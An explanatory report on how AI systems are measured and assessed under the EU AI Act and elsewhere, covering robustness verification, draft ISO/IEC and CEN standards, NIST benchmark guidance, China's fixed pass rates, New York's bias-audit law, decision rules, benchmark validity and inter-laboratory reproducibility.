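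A neural network chains together many calculations like this one, with non-linear steps in between. Finding the exact worst case can take too long, so verification tools often calculate a lower bound for the score. If the bound is positive, the decision is safe. If it is negative, the true worst case might still be positive, so the result is inconclusive unless the tool finds a counterexample. The ISO/IEC (2023) standard on formal methods therefore allows three outcomes: a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. Two assessors could run the same tool, get the same inconclusive result, and disagree about whether the system had failed.

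### Testing a sample of changes

The alternative is to try many changes and count how often they alter the output. Suppose a laboratory tests the simple classifier at ε = 0.4 by drawing changes at random from the permitted range. Those that reverse the decision form a small triangle in one corner of that range, covering one sixty-fourth (1.6 per cent) of its area. If the laboratory tried only 20 changes, it would have about a 73 per cent chance of finding no failure.

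If the laboratory had decided to tolerate a failure rate of up to 2 per cent, it would pass the classifier after testing a very large sample. An assessor who used formal methods with the same ε would reject it because of the counterexample. Both verdicts are defensible, since the statistical one may suit random measurement errors, while the formal one suits cases where an attacker is looking for an input that makes the classifier fail.

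The December 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 covers this second approach (ISO/IEC, 2025). It requires the organisation to describe the system's intended operating conditions, list the changes the system should withstand, and set a threshold before the test. The draft gives no threshold values, and the organisation has to base its threshold on the task, the context and good practice, and justify it in the documentation.

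One method measures how far performance drops under difficult conditions. The draft gives the example of a speech recogniser designed for German as spoken in Germany. Background noise is a difficulty within its intended domain, whereas Austrian German lies outside it. Testing the system on Austrian speakers helps users to understand how it would handle their speech, but does not mean that the provider designed it for them.

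Suppose a speech recogniser gets 95 per cent of words right in a quiet room and 88 per cent with background noise. It counts as robust if the provider's limit on the drop in accuracy is higher than seven percentage points. A second recogniser scores 60 and 58 per cent. It counts as more robust because its drop is only two points, although it is much less accurate in both conditions. An assessor needs the accuracy figures as well as the drop to avoid rewarding a system that is consistently bad.

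The draft also describes methods for estimating how close a network is to changing its decisions, or how simply its outputs are arranged. It recommends using some of these only to compare models, because they do not provide an absolute assessment. A buyer could use them to choose between two triage systems, but not to establish whether either was robust enough.

After release, the provider must regularly collect data that represent current use and repeat the tests against the same thresholds. This is one of the few provisions in measurement standards that directly address the Act's requirement that a system perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. Providers must also test meaningful combinations of changes, since a camera that works in rain and in darkness separately may fail when it is both raining and dark.

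### Why this does not carry over to a chatbot

The definition of local robustness requires a measure of distance between inputs and a way to tell whether two outputs are the same, but a chatbot provides neither.

The number of letters that differ between two sentences is not a reliable measure of how much their meanings differ. A customer might ask a bank's chatbot, "Can I cancel my card now?" Changing one letter gives "Can I cancel my card not?", which is probably a typing error. The same change turns "The transfer is now urgent" into "The transfer is not urgent", which reverses the meaning. "I want to get rid of my card, is that possible today?" shares few words with the customer's original question but asks nearly the same thing.

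Someone could instead try to list harmless rewordings of a request, but people will disagree about what belongs on the list. A good chatbot should respond differently if a customer adds that her card was stolen, but probably not if she writes in dialect. If she sounds distressed, some banks would want a gentler answer and others the same one. The testers at the bank in Luxembourg could count the chatbot's uneven refusals as a fault only because they had judged the requests similar enough to be treated alike.

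A chatbot's outputs are also hard to compare, because it may phrase its answer differently each time it is asked the same question. The assessor has to decide whether two answers agree in substance, whereas with a classifier they only have to check whether the decision changed. Without an agreed set of inputs and an exact test for equal outputs, the assessor cannot calculate a figure equivalent to the simple classifier's 0.33.

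The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 includes tests for text. A laboratory can swap neighbouring letters or add random web addresses to the end of a message, and check whether the output changes. This gives a clear failure rate for a system that sorts reviews into positive and negative, but it covers a small and rather artificial part of how customers vary their questions to a chatbot.

A committee could make progress by narrowing the task. It might collect 500 common questions about bank cards, have native speakers write and check ten rewordings of each, and define the facts each answer must contain. Laboratories could then compare failure rates on the same 5,000 questions. They would learn how a chatbot handles those questions, but could not prove how it would handle others. Developers could also train their systems on the list once it became public.

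### Bias, data and the choice of tests

The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, covers bias in the data and bias from the design of the algorithm. DIN says its scope includes bias that the provider and the organisation using the system do not want, "according to their specification". This wording matters because measures of bias can conflict.

Suppose the recruitment tool's 10,000 applicants are 5,000 men, of whom 600 are suitable, and 5,000 women, of whom 400 are suitable. In each group, the tool selects 80 per cent of the suitable people and 10 per cent of the unsuitable people.

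| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants selected | 480 of 600 | 320 of 400 |
| Unsuitable applicants selected | 440 of 4,400 | 460 of 4,600 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Share of all applicants selected | 18.4% | 15.6% |

An assessor finds no difference between men and women when comparing recall, but a gap of almost three percentage points when comparing selection rates. If the vendor's specification mentions only recall, the gap in selection rates may not count as unwanted. Earlier discrimination could also have influenced who appears suitable, and neither calculation would detect this. A standard that defined both measures would at least ensure that laboratories calculated them the same way.

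The companion draft on datasets, prEN 18284, defines metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*. It applies to both training and test data. An assessor could use it to check whether the applicants in the test set resemble the people who will apply to an employer.

Two international documents are more general. ISO/IEC 25059 defines a quality model for AI systems in which robustness is part of reliability. It uses "functional correctness" for how well a system produces correct results, whereas the robustness drafters prefer "performance" and the AI Act uses "accuracy". An assessor who works with all three has to check that the terms mean the same thing. A companion specification from ISO/IEC (2024) gives guidance on evaluating a system with the quality model, and its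 committee has already marked it for revision.

The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers the testing of AI systems. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2025) applies an established series on software testing to AI and uses the system's risks to select suitable techniques. It was the first part to be published, according to *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026) by SGS, a testing and certification company. ISO/IEC still listed Part 3, on verification and validation analysis, as a draft. A tester who follows Part 2 should be able to explain why she tested the triage software on patients with unusual symptoms, but another tester who rated the risks differently could follow the same document and test something else.

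### NIST's guidance on language models

NIST has focused on the systems for which the international standards offer the least guidance. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the first public draft of AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark evaluations of language models. In these evaluations, software gives a model a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores its responses.

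NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides the practices into three groups. Evaluators first define what they want to find out and select suitable benchmarks, then implement and run the evaluation, and finally analyse and report the results. An evaluator testing the bank's chatbot might begin by asking whether it gives correct information about fees, which a popular benchmark of school science questions would not measure. She would then record settings, such as the exact instructions to the model, so that another team could repeat the test.

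The practices are voluntary. NIST describes them as preliminary and acknowledges that such evaluations cannot meet every objective. The comment period ended on 31 March 2026, and apparently no final version had appeared by early December. A separate NIST publication, AI 800-3, covers the statistical uncertainty of benchmark results.

NIST is also trying to speed up formal standardisation with "zero drafts". Its staff write a first text with input from the public and offer it to a standards committee as a starting point. The pilot has two topics. The draft on documentation, which lists the information that developers should or could publish about models and datasets, is further along. NIST asked for comments on the first public draft by 16 September 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026).

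The other topic is testing, evaluation, verification and validation, for which NIST had published only an outline. The draft will offer a general framework and not focus on specific methods. According to the outline, NIST plans to submit the draft to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If SC 42 takes it up, it could become an international standard, but laboratories would still need to find their test methods elsewhere.

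Another draft, AI 200-2, takes this flexibility further. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes its four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations "rather than relying on one-size-fits-all tests". NIST (2026) accepted comments on the draft until 6 October. A hospital and a bank would each get tests that suit them better than a common benchmark, but two hospitals could end up with different tests for the same triage software. A supplier would then be unable to use one hospital's result to satisfy the other.

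A new NIST programme, AITE, instead gives different models the same test. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST runs the models on data their developers have not seen, beginning with models that process both images and text. Developers cannot train a model on a hidden test, as they can on a public list of questions, but outsiders cannot inspect the questions while they remain secret.

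Other governments have also kept their guidance narrow. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of public bodies that evaluate advanced AI, does not cover how to build an evaluation or how to interpret its results. It also leaves out adversarial testing, in which people look for ways around a model's safeguards.

### Fixed suites and configurable tools

Researchers have tried to connect the AI Act to tests without waiting for the standards. The best-known attempt, COMPL-AI, published in October 2024, translates the Act's obligations into 18 technical requirements and tests language models against them with 27 benchmarks. COMPL-AI evaluated 12 models that were prominent at the time and found weaknesses in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness, as well as shortcomings in the benchmarks themselves. Developers have since replaced those models, so the scores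 are out of date, but the mapping is still a useful example of how to turn a legal text into tests a computer can run.

COMPL-AI runs the same tests on every model, which makes them easy to compare. However, its developers had to decide what each legal requirement meant, and no authority or standards body has to accept their interpretation. The suite also covers only language models, so it would not help with the pedestrian detector. Even a language model with good scores could perform badly in a particular recruitment tool.

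In *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator*, Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues (2026) describe the flexible open-source software they built for regulatory sandboxes, which every member state must have by August 2027. Authorities, providers and technical testers all work on sandbox assessments, often with tools whose outputs are hard to compare. The researchers derived 11 requirements for the software from the Act, talks with authorities and their own experience as testers. For example, the software must accept tests from many sources and run entirely on a hospital's own computers if patient data cannot leave the building.

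Participants begin an assessment by describing the system and what they want to know. They then choose tests from a catalogue, and the software converts the results into a common format. It shows lawyers, engineers and managers different displays of the same evidence and generates reports for each audience. A log makes it possible to detect whether anyone has altered the results.

The researchers used an early version in a real sandbox, where it contributed to the official exit report that a provider receives. The pilot covered converting results and reporting. It did not test several other parts of the design, including choosing tests for each case, connecting outside tools and the option of running the software on the provider's own premises.

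A common format will help authorities to collect findings from different countries, which the Act expects the Commission's AI Office to do, but it will not make the findings comparable. Buscemi and colleagues assume that nobody can prescribe metrics and thresholds in advance for every system. If one sandbox measures a recruitment tool's recall and another its precision, the software can store both numbers in the same database, but an official cannot use them to rank the two tools. A catalogue could help more if authorities agreed on a small core of tests for each common use and let participants add others.

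### Coverage at the end of 2026

The final table compares properties in the AI Act with the methods in the documents discussed here. "Usable" means that a laboratory can follow a published standard and get a result that others can repeat. "Partial" means that the method is still a draft or covers only part of the property. "None" means that no recognised standard among these documents provides a suitable test, although researchers may have their own benchmarks.

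| Property | Coverage | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in sorting inputs into categories | Usable | ISO/IEC 4213 has covered this since 2022 |
| Accuracy in computer vision | Partial | prEN 18281 is a draft, and results depend on settings such as the matching threshold |
| Accuracy in translation, summarisation and similar tasks | Partial | ISO/IEC 23282 is a draft, and simple metrics can miss errors of meaning |
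| Accuracy of a chatbot in open conversation | None | NIST's draft practices guide the evaluator but are not a standard |
| Robustness to small numerical changes | Usable | ISO/IEC 24029-2 applies once the assessor has chosen a distance and ε, but may give no result |
| Robustness to noise, typing errors and new conditions | Partial | ISO/IEC 24029-3 is a draft |
| Robustness of a chatbot to rewording | None | There is no agreed set of harmless rewordings |
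| Consistent performance over the lifecycle | Partial | ISO/IEC 24029-3 requires repeated tests, but only of robustness |
| Resistance to inputs designed to mislead a model | Partial | Formal methods cover small changes; the European cybersecurity standard is a draft |
| Absence of harmful bias | Partial | prEN 18283 is a draft, and measures of bias can conflict |
| Quality of training and test data | Partial | prEN 18284 is still in preparation |
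| Effective human oversight | None | No document here tests whether people notice and correct a system's errors |

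## Who sets the pass mark

The acceptance threshold determines whether the recruitment tool's recall of 80 per cent is a pass. The tool passes if the threshold is 75 per cent and fails if it is 85 per cent.

If a tool must identify at least 75 per cent of suitable applicants, it can overlook up to 250 in every 1,000. At 85 per cent, it can overlook up to 150. Someone has to decide how many are too many, because more testing would not show which threshold is right. That decision also divides the burden of errors between vendors, employers and applicants.

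General standards mostly leave the pass mark to others. The draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, "does not specify acceptable risk levels", and CEN-CENELEC instead regulate the procedure for setting them. The provider's management is responsible for a policy on how to establish the criteria for acceptable risk. The provider also needs a process for setting and updating the criteria for residual risk, and a separate process for the overall residual risk.

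Two annexes give guidance on the criteria, but an auditor cannot fail a provider for ignoring it. One covers the objective evidence behind the criteria, which the draft defines as "data supporting the existence or verity of something". A provider can obtain this evidence by observation, measurement, testing or other means. In the triage example, the provider might support its limit of one seriously harmed patient in 100,000 with data on how often experienced nurses misjudge patients without software. The other annex covers how the protection of fundamental rights varies and how to set criteria for "interferences" with them. In human rights law, an interference can be lawful if it is sufficiently justified, so the word implies that some interferences may be acceptable.

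### Four possible answers

Bisconti and Galisai would leave thresholds to each sector. In their model, general standards define families of tests and the form of the evidence, and a profile for each sector sets the thresholds. A clinical profile could use a general robustness test and require a triage system to reach a minimum sensitivity (the medical term for recall) and specificity (the share of non-urgent patients it ranks correctly). It could also require the system's confidence to stay calibrated across demographic groups. A rail transport profile could use the same tests with different thresholds.

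They argue mainly that tolerance for error depends on the field. A miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis, so no general standard can set a meaningful figure for both. The two triage providers in the earlier example, whose limits differed by a factor of five, would have to meet the same limit under a clinical profile. Laboratories could also reuse their tools and skills across sectors.

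Bisconti and Galisai recognise that the model could leave gaps. The sector authority and the digital technology authority may each assume that the other is responsible for a control, so that neither checks it. They recommend cross-training and cooperation. The model also depends on someone in the sector being able to write the profile. Medicine and rail transport have long-established safety institutions that could do so, but recruitment software is used in every industry and has no obvious equivalent.

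Most current drafts leave the threshold to the provider, who has to justify it. The provider usually knows the system and its intended purpose best, and can revise the threshold when the product changes. A single minimum recall for all recruitment tools would treat the hiring of surgeons and of seasonal warehouse staff alike. But a provider whose tool reaches 80 per cent has an incentive to conclude that 75 is enough. An assessor can reject a poor justification, but has little basis for rejecting a well-written one for a threshold that suits the provider. Developers of the most capable AI models are in a similar position when they set thresholds in their safety frameworks.

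A regulator could set the threshold instead, as EU law does for lead in toys. A pass mark distributes risk between companies and the public, which is a good reason to leave the decision to people who answer to voters or to an elected government. Every provider would face the same number and know it before starting development. But the regulator would need to know, for each use, what level is achievable and how much harm each kind of error does. Without this knowledge, it may set a number for whatever is easiest to count.

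One could also argue that nobody should set a threshold where fundamental rights are at stake. A rule that a tool must treat 95 per cent of applicants without discrimination appears to permit discrimination against the other 5 per cent. A woman whom the tool rejects because of her sex has the same complaint however many other people it treated fairly, and a court would examine her case individually. But an assessor has to reach a verdict before the tool is released, when there are only test rates to examine and no individual cases. Few useful systems have an error rate of zero. If the law sets no threshold, each assessor will have to use their own, perhaps without writing it down.

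These answers can be combined. A legislature could set a minimum, sector bodies could raise it for particular uses, and providers could justify their choices above that. For hospital triage, a sector profile seems best because competent institutions exist. For recruitment, a legal minimum seems more realistic than waiting for a profile that nobody is in a position to write. A number could also trigger closer investigation without deciding the outcome, which would answer part of the objection about rights.

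### Fixed pass rates in China

China has chosen fixed numbers for generative AI services offered to the public. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), with the code GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It is aimed mainly at services that can influence public opinion, and supports their registration with the authorities. The standard lists 31 risks, which range from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to gender discrimination, disclosure of trade secrets and invasion of privacy. The main text requires at least 90 per cent of a model's outputs to be free of all of them. An annex of reference methods specifies how to test this and adds further pass rates:

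| What the assessor tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Generated content, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks |
| Generated content, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |
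| Training data of each type, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data of each type, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

Once the answers have been sorted into acceptable and unacceptable, the result requires no further judgement. A model with 905 acceptable answers out of 1,000 passes this part of the assessment, and one with 895 fails. The two refusal tests complement each other well, because a chatbot that refused every question would pass the first and fail the second. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and other companies helped the regulator draft the standard, along with universities and state bodies.

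However, the Chinese standard sets no general pass mark for accuracy, a property that European drafters are finding hard to specify. It requires providers to use technical measures to make answers more accurate and reliable, but the assessor checks only whether such measures exist. Grossly inaccurate content is one of the 31 risks for sensitive services such as medical information, but an ordinary chatbot could get half of its arithmetic wrong and still pass.

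The 90 per cent figure also treats all failures as equally serious. An answer that insults people of a certain age lowers the score by as much as one that promotes terrorism. The annex requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each type of discrimination. If a bank had 2,000 questions, including 50 on age discrimination, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of those 50. A model could fail all 25, answer everything else acceptably, and score 97.5 per cent.

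The standard specifies the size and coverage of the question bank and requires updates at least once a month, but it does not supply the questions. An assessor with easier questions will therefore find more models above 90 per cent. Assessors also need their own procedures for recognising each risk in an answer, so applying the exact figures still requires some professional judgement.

*Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes the standards to Chinese leaders' concern about content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. A high score therefore partly measures political conformity. A regulator with different aims could still use the same sample sizes and pass rates for other risks. CSET also questions how far Chinese companies will follow the standards while they rush to develop new models.

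### A metric without a pass mark in New York

New York City has enforced its bias-audit law, Local Law 144 of 2021, since July 2023. Employers who use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor examine each tool for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool.

The auditor calculates the selection rate, which is the share of applicants the tool selects, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. Dividing a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group gives the impact ratio. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the impact ratio for women is

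0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

The four-fifths rule, part of guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, provides a benchmark for the impact ratio. Under this rule, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against discrimination at work, has called it "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio below 0.8 is a reason to look more closely but does not prove discrimination, and an employer with a higher ratio can still be sued. The recruitment tool from the earlier example selects 18.4 per cent of men and 15.6 per cent of women, so its ratio is about 0.85 and it would attract less attention.

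Local Law 144 does not adopt the four-fifths rule or any other threshold. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, confirms that the law does not require employers to act on the audit results. Under this law, an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.3, can publish the figure and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

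*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the law does not specify whether an audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, including what recruiters do with the tool's output. For tools that give each candidate a score, the auditor calculates the impact ratio by comparing the shares of each group that score above the median. *Local Law 144* (Filippi and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can miss differences elsewhere in the distribution. For example, if half of the men and half of the women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1, even if the employer interviews only the top 5 per cent and all of them are men.

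In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied how employers responded in the law's first months. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. After checking the students' findings and contacting the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no published audit might have no such tool, might consider its tool exempt, or might be hiding a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance".

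Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Wright and colleagues suggest that this is because publishing a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue the employer under federal law, while the city's fines are at most $1,500 per violation per day. They argue that the law should set a minimum ratio, "even if that floor is fundamentally arbitrary and blunt". A minimum would at least give employers a reason to fix a tool with a low ratio. But it would not reveal which employers had wrongly declared their tools exempt, so the city would also have to reduce employers' discretion to decide whether their tools are covered.

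Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of them. This is less favourable than the earlier result but does not necessarily contradict it, because each audit contains many ratios and only one has to be low for the audit to be counted. In 54 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate, as the law requires. Auditors evidently disagreed about which groups to compare, even though the law gives a formula.

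Missing data made the results even less certain. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if all the missing people belonged to the group in question, 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. If the missing people resembled the known ones, the figure was 28 per cent. The law sets no pass mark, so auditors can set their own. One auditor declared in its reports that tools "passed" its standards, even when most applicants' data were missing, and the researchers found no published report in which it had failed a tool.

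The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, later examined how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, reviewed the agency's procedures and made test calls to the city's complaint line. They also repeated the agency's review of 32 companies that had published bias audits. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, a firm that carries out bias audits. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of the test calls never reached the agency. The state found at least 17 potential problems among the 32 companies, where the city had found one.

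Two public bodies rarely check the same material against the same law, and here their results differed greatly. The law's vagueness explains only part of the gap, because the city's reviewers had not used their own formal workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. A pass mark for the impact ratio would not have settled any of these. The agency agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to search proactively for employers who might be breaking the law.

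The federal benchmark is also losing official support. In June 2026, the US Justice Department concluded that the 1978 guidelines' treatment of adverse impact conflicted with federal employment law, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The government's personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its own rules on 31 July. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC had sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, and the National Law Review gives November 2026 as the projected date for final action. If the guidelines are rescinded, auditors in New York could still compare ratios with 0.8, but the agencies that issued that benchmark would no longer support it.

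### Decision rules

A laboratory tests only a sample of what a system can do, so an assessor has to account for chance even when the pass mark is fixed. An assessor uses a decision rule to turn an uncertain measurement into a pass or a fail, given an acceptance threshold. The simplest rule is to pass any system whose measured result reaches the threshold. The Chinese standard uses this rule, with no margin for sampling error.

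Consider a pass mark of 90 per cent and a sample of 1,000 answers, drawn at random from a much larger pool. A system whose true rate is 89 per cent ought to fail. But its measured rate varies from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of

√(0.89 × 0.11 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0099,

or about one percentage point. The system is only one point below the pass mark, so a slightly lucky sample is enough, and it passes about one time in six. A system with a true rate of 91 per cent ought to pass but fails about one time in eight.

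An assessor can reduce either error by adding a safety margin, but this increases the other:

| Acceptable answers needed out of 1,000 | Chance that a system at 89% passes | Chance that a system at 91% fails |
|---|---|---|
| 885 | 71% | Under 1% |
| 900 | 17% | 12% |
| 916 | Under 1% | 73% |

The strictest of these rules gives the most protection to people whom a bad system would harm and the least to providers with good systems. The most lenient does the reverse. Which is appropriate depends on who has to prove what. If a provider must show before sale that its system reaches 90 per cent, 916 is a reasonable requirement, because a system exactly at 90 per cent would score that high only about one time in twenty. If an authority must show that a system already on the market is below 90 per cent, it should require a result under 885 for the same reason. At 900, neither has proved its claim.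 A law that specifies the pass mark but not the decision rule does not settle what happens then.

A larger sample reduces both errors. With 10,000 answers and no margin, each of the two systems would get the wrong verdict less than one time in 1,000. But for a chatbot, people may have to read all 10,000 answers.

Allowing retries also makes a pass more likely. If the provider of the 89 per cent system may try again with a new sample whenever it fails, its chance of passing at least once in three attempts is about 43 per cent. The Chinese standard makes a pass less likely by requiring the model to pass both the human check and the software check. If the two samples were independent and both checks judged every answer correctly, the 89 per cent system would pass both only about one time in 35, but the 91 per cent system would fail at least one of them almost one time in four. Requiring both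 passes works like a safety margin, although the standard does not describe it as one.

Bisconti and Galisai want standards to require confidence intervals for safety-related metrics, and laboratories to report how much results vary between runs and between hardware configurations. They also ask for a predefined decision rule that triggers a new evaluation when a system changes significantly. Fixing the rule beforehand matters for the first assessment too, because a provider that has seen a result of 903 will prefer a rule without a margin, while a competitor will prefer one with a margin.

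Chance affects selection rates more in small groups, and the New York law offers little guidance on how to allow for it. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has set no specific requirement for statistical significance, but lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. In a pool of 1,000 applicants, a group of 20 is just large enough that the audit must include it. If the most selected group has a selection rate of 40 per cent, the small group has an impact ratio of 1 with eight selections and 0.75 with six. An auditor who applied the four-fifths rule mechanically would report adverse impact because of those two decisions. An auditor who accepted no more than a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm would report it only if the tool selected three or fewer of the 20, a ratio of at most about 0.38.

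## Whether tests are valid and laboratories agree

Before a standard can rely on a test method, the method needs construct validity, meaning that it measures the property its users think it measures. It also needs reproducibility, meaning that different laboratories get similar results when they apply it to the same system. A decision rule allows for chance in the sample of questions, but it does not correct for poor validity or poor reproducibility.

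A test method can be valid without giving consistent results across laboratories, or the reverse. If a standard for recruitment tools required laboratories to count the spelling mistakes in a tool's summaries of applicants, every laboratory would get the same number, but none would learn whether the tool finds suitable people. A panel of experienced recruiters who discussed each of the tool's decisions would be assessing the right thing, but a second panel might well disagree with them.

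### What a benchmark score is evidence of

Construct validity is a concept from psychological testing, where psychologists cannot observe traits such as personality directly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply it to language model benchmarks, asking how far a score supports a claim about the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. For example, GSM8K is a set of school maths word problems that its developers use to study reasoning. A model that reasons correctly but makes a multiplication error gets no credit, so the score partly measures arithmetic. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for school maths, but they would want more evidence before anyone used it to make claims about logical reasoning.

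To check a test's validity, an assessor can ask whether the questions cover all the important parts of the property, whether the score predicts performance in real use, and whether it correlates with scores on other tests of the same property but not with scores on tests of different ones. For the recruitment tool, the assessor might check prediction by following the people the tool selected through their first year in the job. That would take much longer than scoring the tool against recruiters' past decisions.

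Bean and colleagues also examined how often benchmark developers address such questions. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced a benchmark for language models, selected from 46,114 articles published up to 2024 at six leading conferences. About 78 per cent of the articles defined what the benchmark measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 per cent offered evidence of construct validity, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

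These percentages are approximate. For the 46 articles reviewed by two experts each, agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. Still, standards committees that need tests for language models are likely to draw on this research, and much of it contains no argument for validity for them to examine.

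### A benchmark that experts had already checked

Validity can be hard to establish even when a computer does the marking. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source software projects. A model receives the project's code and a description of a fault, and has to write a fix. The fix counts as correct if it passes tests that the model has not seen. Three software developers checked each problem before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024. The research group Epoch AI nevertheless estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the problems contained errors, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

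OpenAI later examined 138 problems that one of its models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. According to *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4 per cent). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. One test looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the problem description, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In 26 others, the tests checked for functionality that the description did not mention.

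The 138 problems were not a random sample, so the 59.4 per cent figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed problems alone are 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500, well above Epoch AI's estimate.

The tests can also be too lenient, because they check for less than a maintainer expects of a fix. The evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers of these projects to review fixes that had passed, covering 95 of the 500 problems, and they would have rejected many of them (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026).

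Contamination also threatens validity. It occurs when a model has seen the test questions or answers during training. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the description. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a setting that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model recalled it from the project's release notes. If the model solved all 31 from memory, this added 6.2 percentage points to its score.

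OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score only about 70 per cent, so some successes must have come from broken tasks, for instance where weak tests let an incomplete fix pass.

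If a regulator had written either benchmark into a standard when the benchmark was new, providers would have had to pass a test with dozens of faulty questions. Software is also relatively easy to assess because a grader can run the code, whereas a laboratory testing a bank's chatbot has no comparable way to check whether an answer was helpful.

### How other fields measure agreement

Laboratories that measure lead in toys have an established way to check reproducibility. Under the international standard ISO 5725, an organiser sends identical samples to several laboratories, and each measures them more than once with the same written method. Results vary within a laboratory because of small chance differences between one measurement and the next. They vary between laboratories because of differences in equipment, staff and habits. The two variances add up:

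reproducibility variance = within-laboratory variance + between-laboratory variance.

Suppose four laboratories each test the same chatbot twice and get scores of 79 and 81 per cent, 82 and 84, 76 and 78, and 79 and 81. Each pair of scores has a variance of 2. The four averages, 80, 83, 77 and 80, have a variance of 6. Chance variation within laboratories accounts for 1 of this 6, because averaging two scores halves their variance. The remaining 5 is the between-laboratory variance. A single score therefore has a variance of 2 + 5 = 7, more than two-thirds of which comes from differences between laboratories.

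The margin of error on an AI test often covers only the sampling of questions. If a chatbot answers 80 per cent of 500 questions correctly, the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.0179,

or about 1.8 percentage points, and the 95 per cent margin is about ±3.5 points. Now let the laboratories' choices of prompt, tools and grader add a spread with a standard deviation of 3 points. The combined standard error is

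√(1.79² + 3²) ≈ 3.49 points,

and the margin grows to about ±6.8. With the narrower margin, the chatbot is clearly above a threshold of 75 per cent. With the wider one, its true score could be as low as 73.

Asking more questions reduces only the part of the error that comes from the questions:

| Test design | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| One laboratory, 500 questions | ±6.8 points |
| One laboratory, 2,000 questions | ±6.1 points |
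| Four laboratories, 500 different questions each | ±3.4 points |

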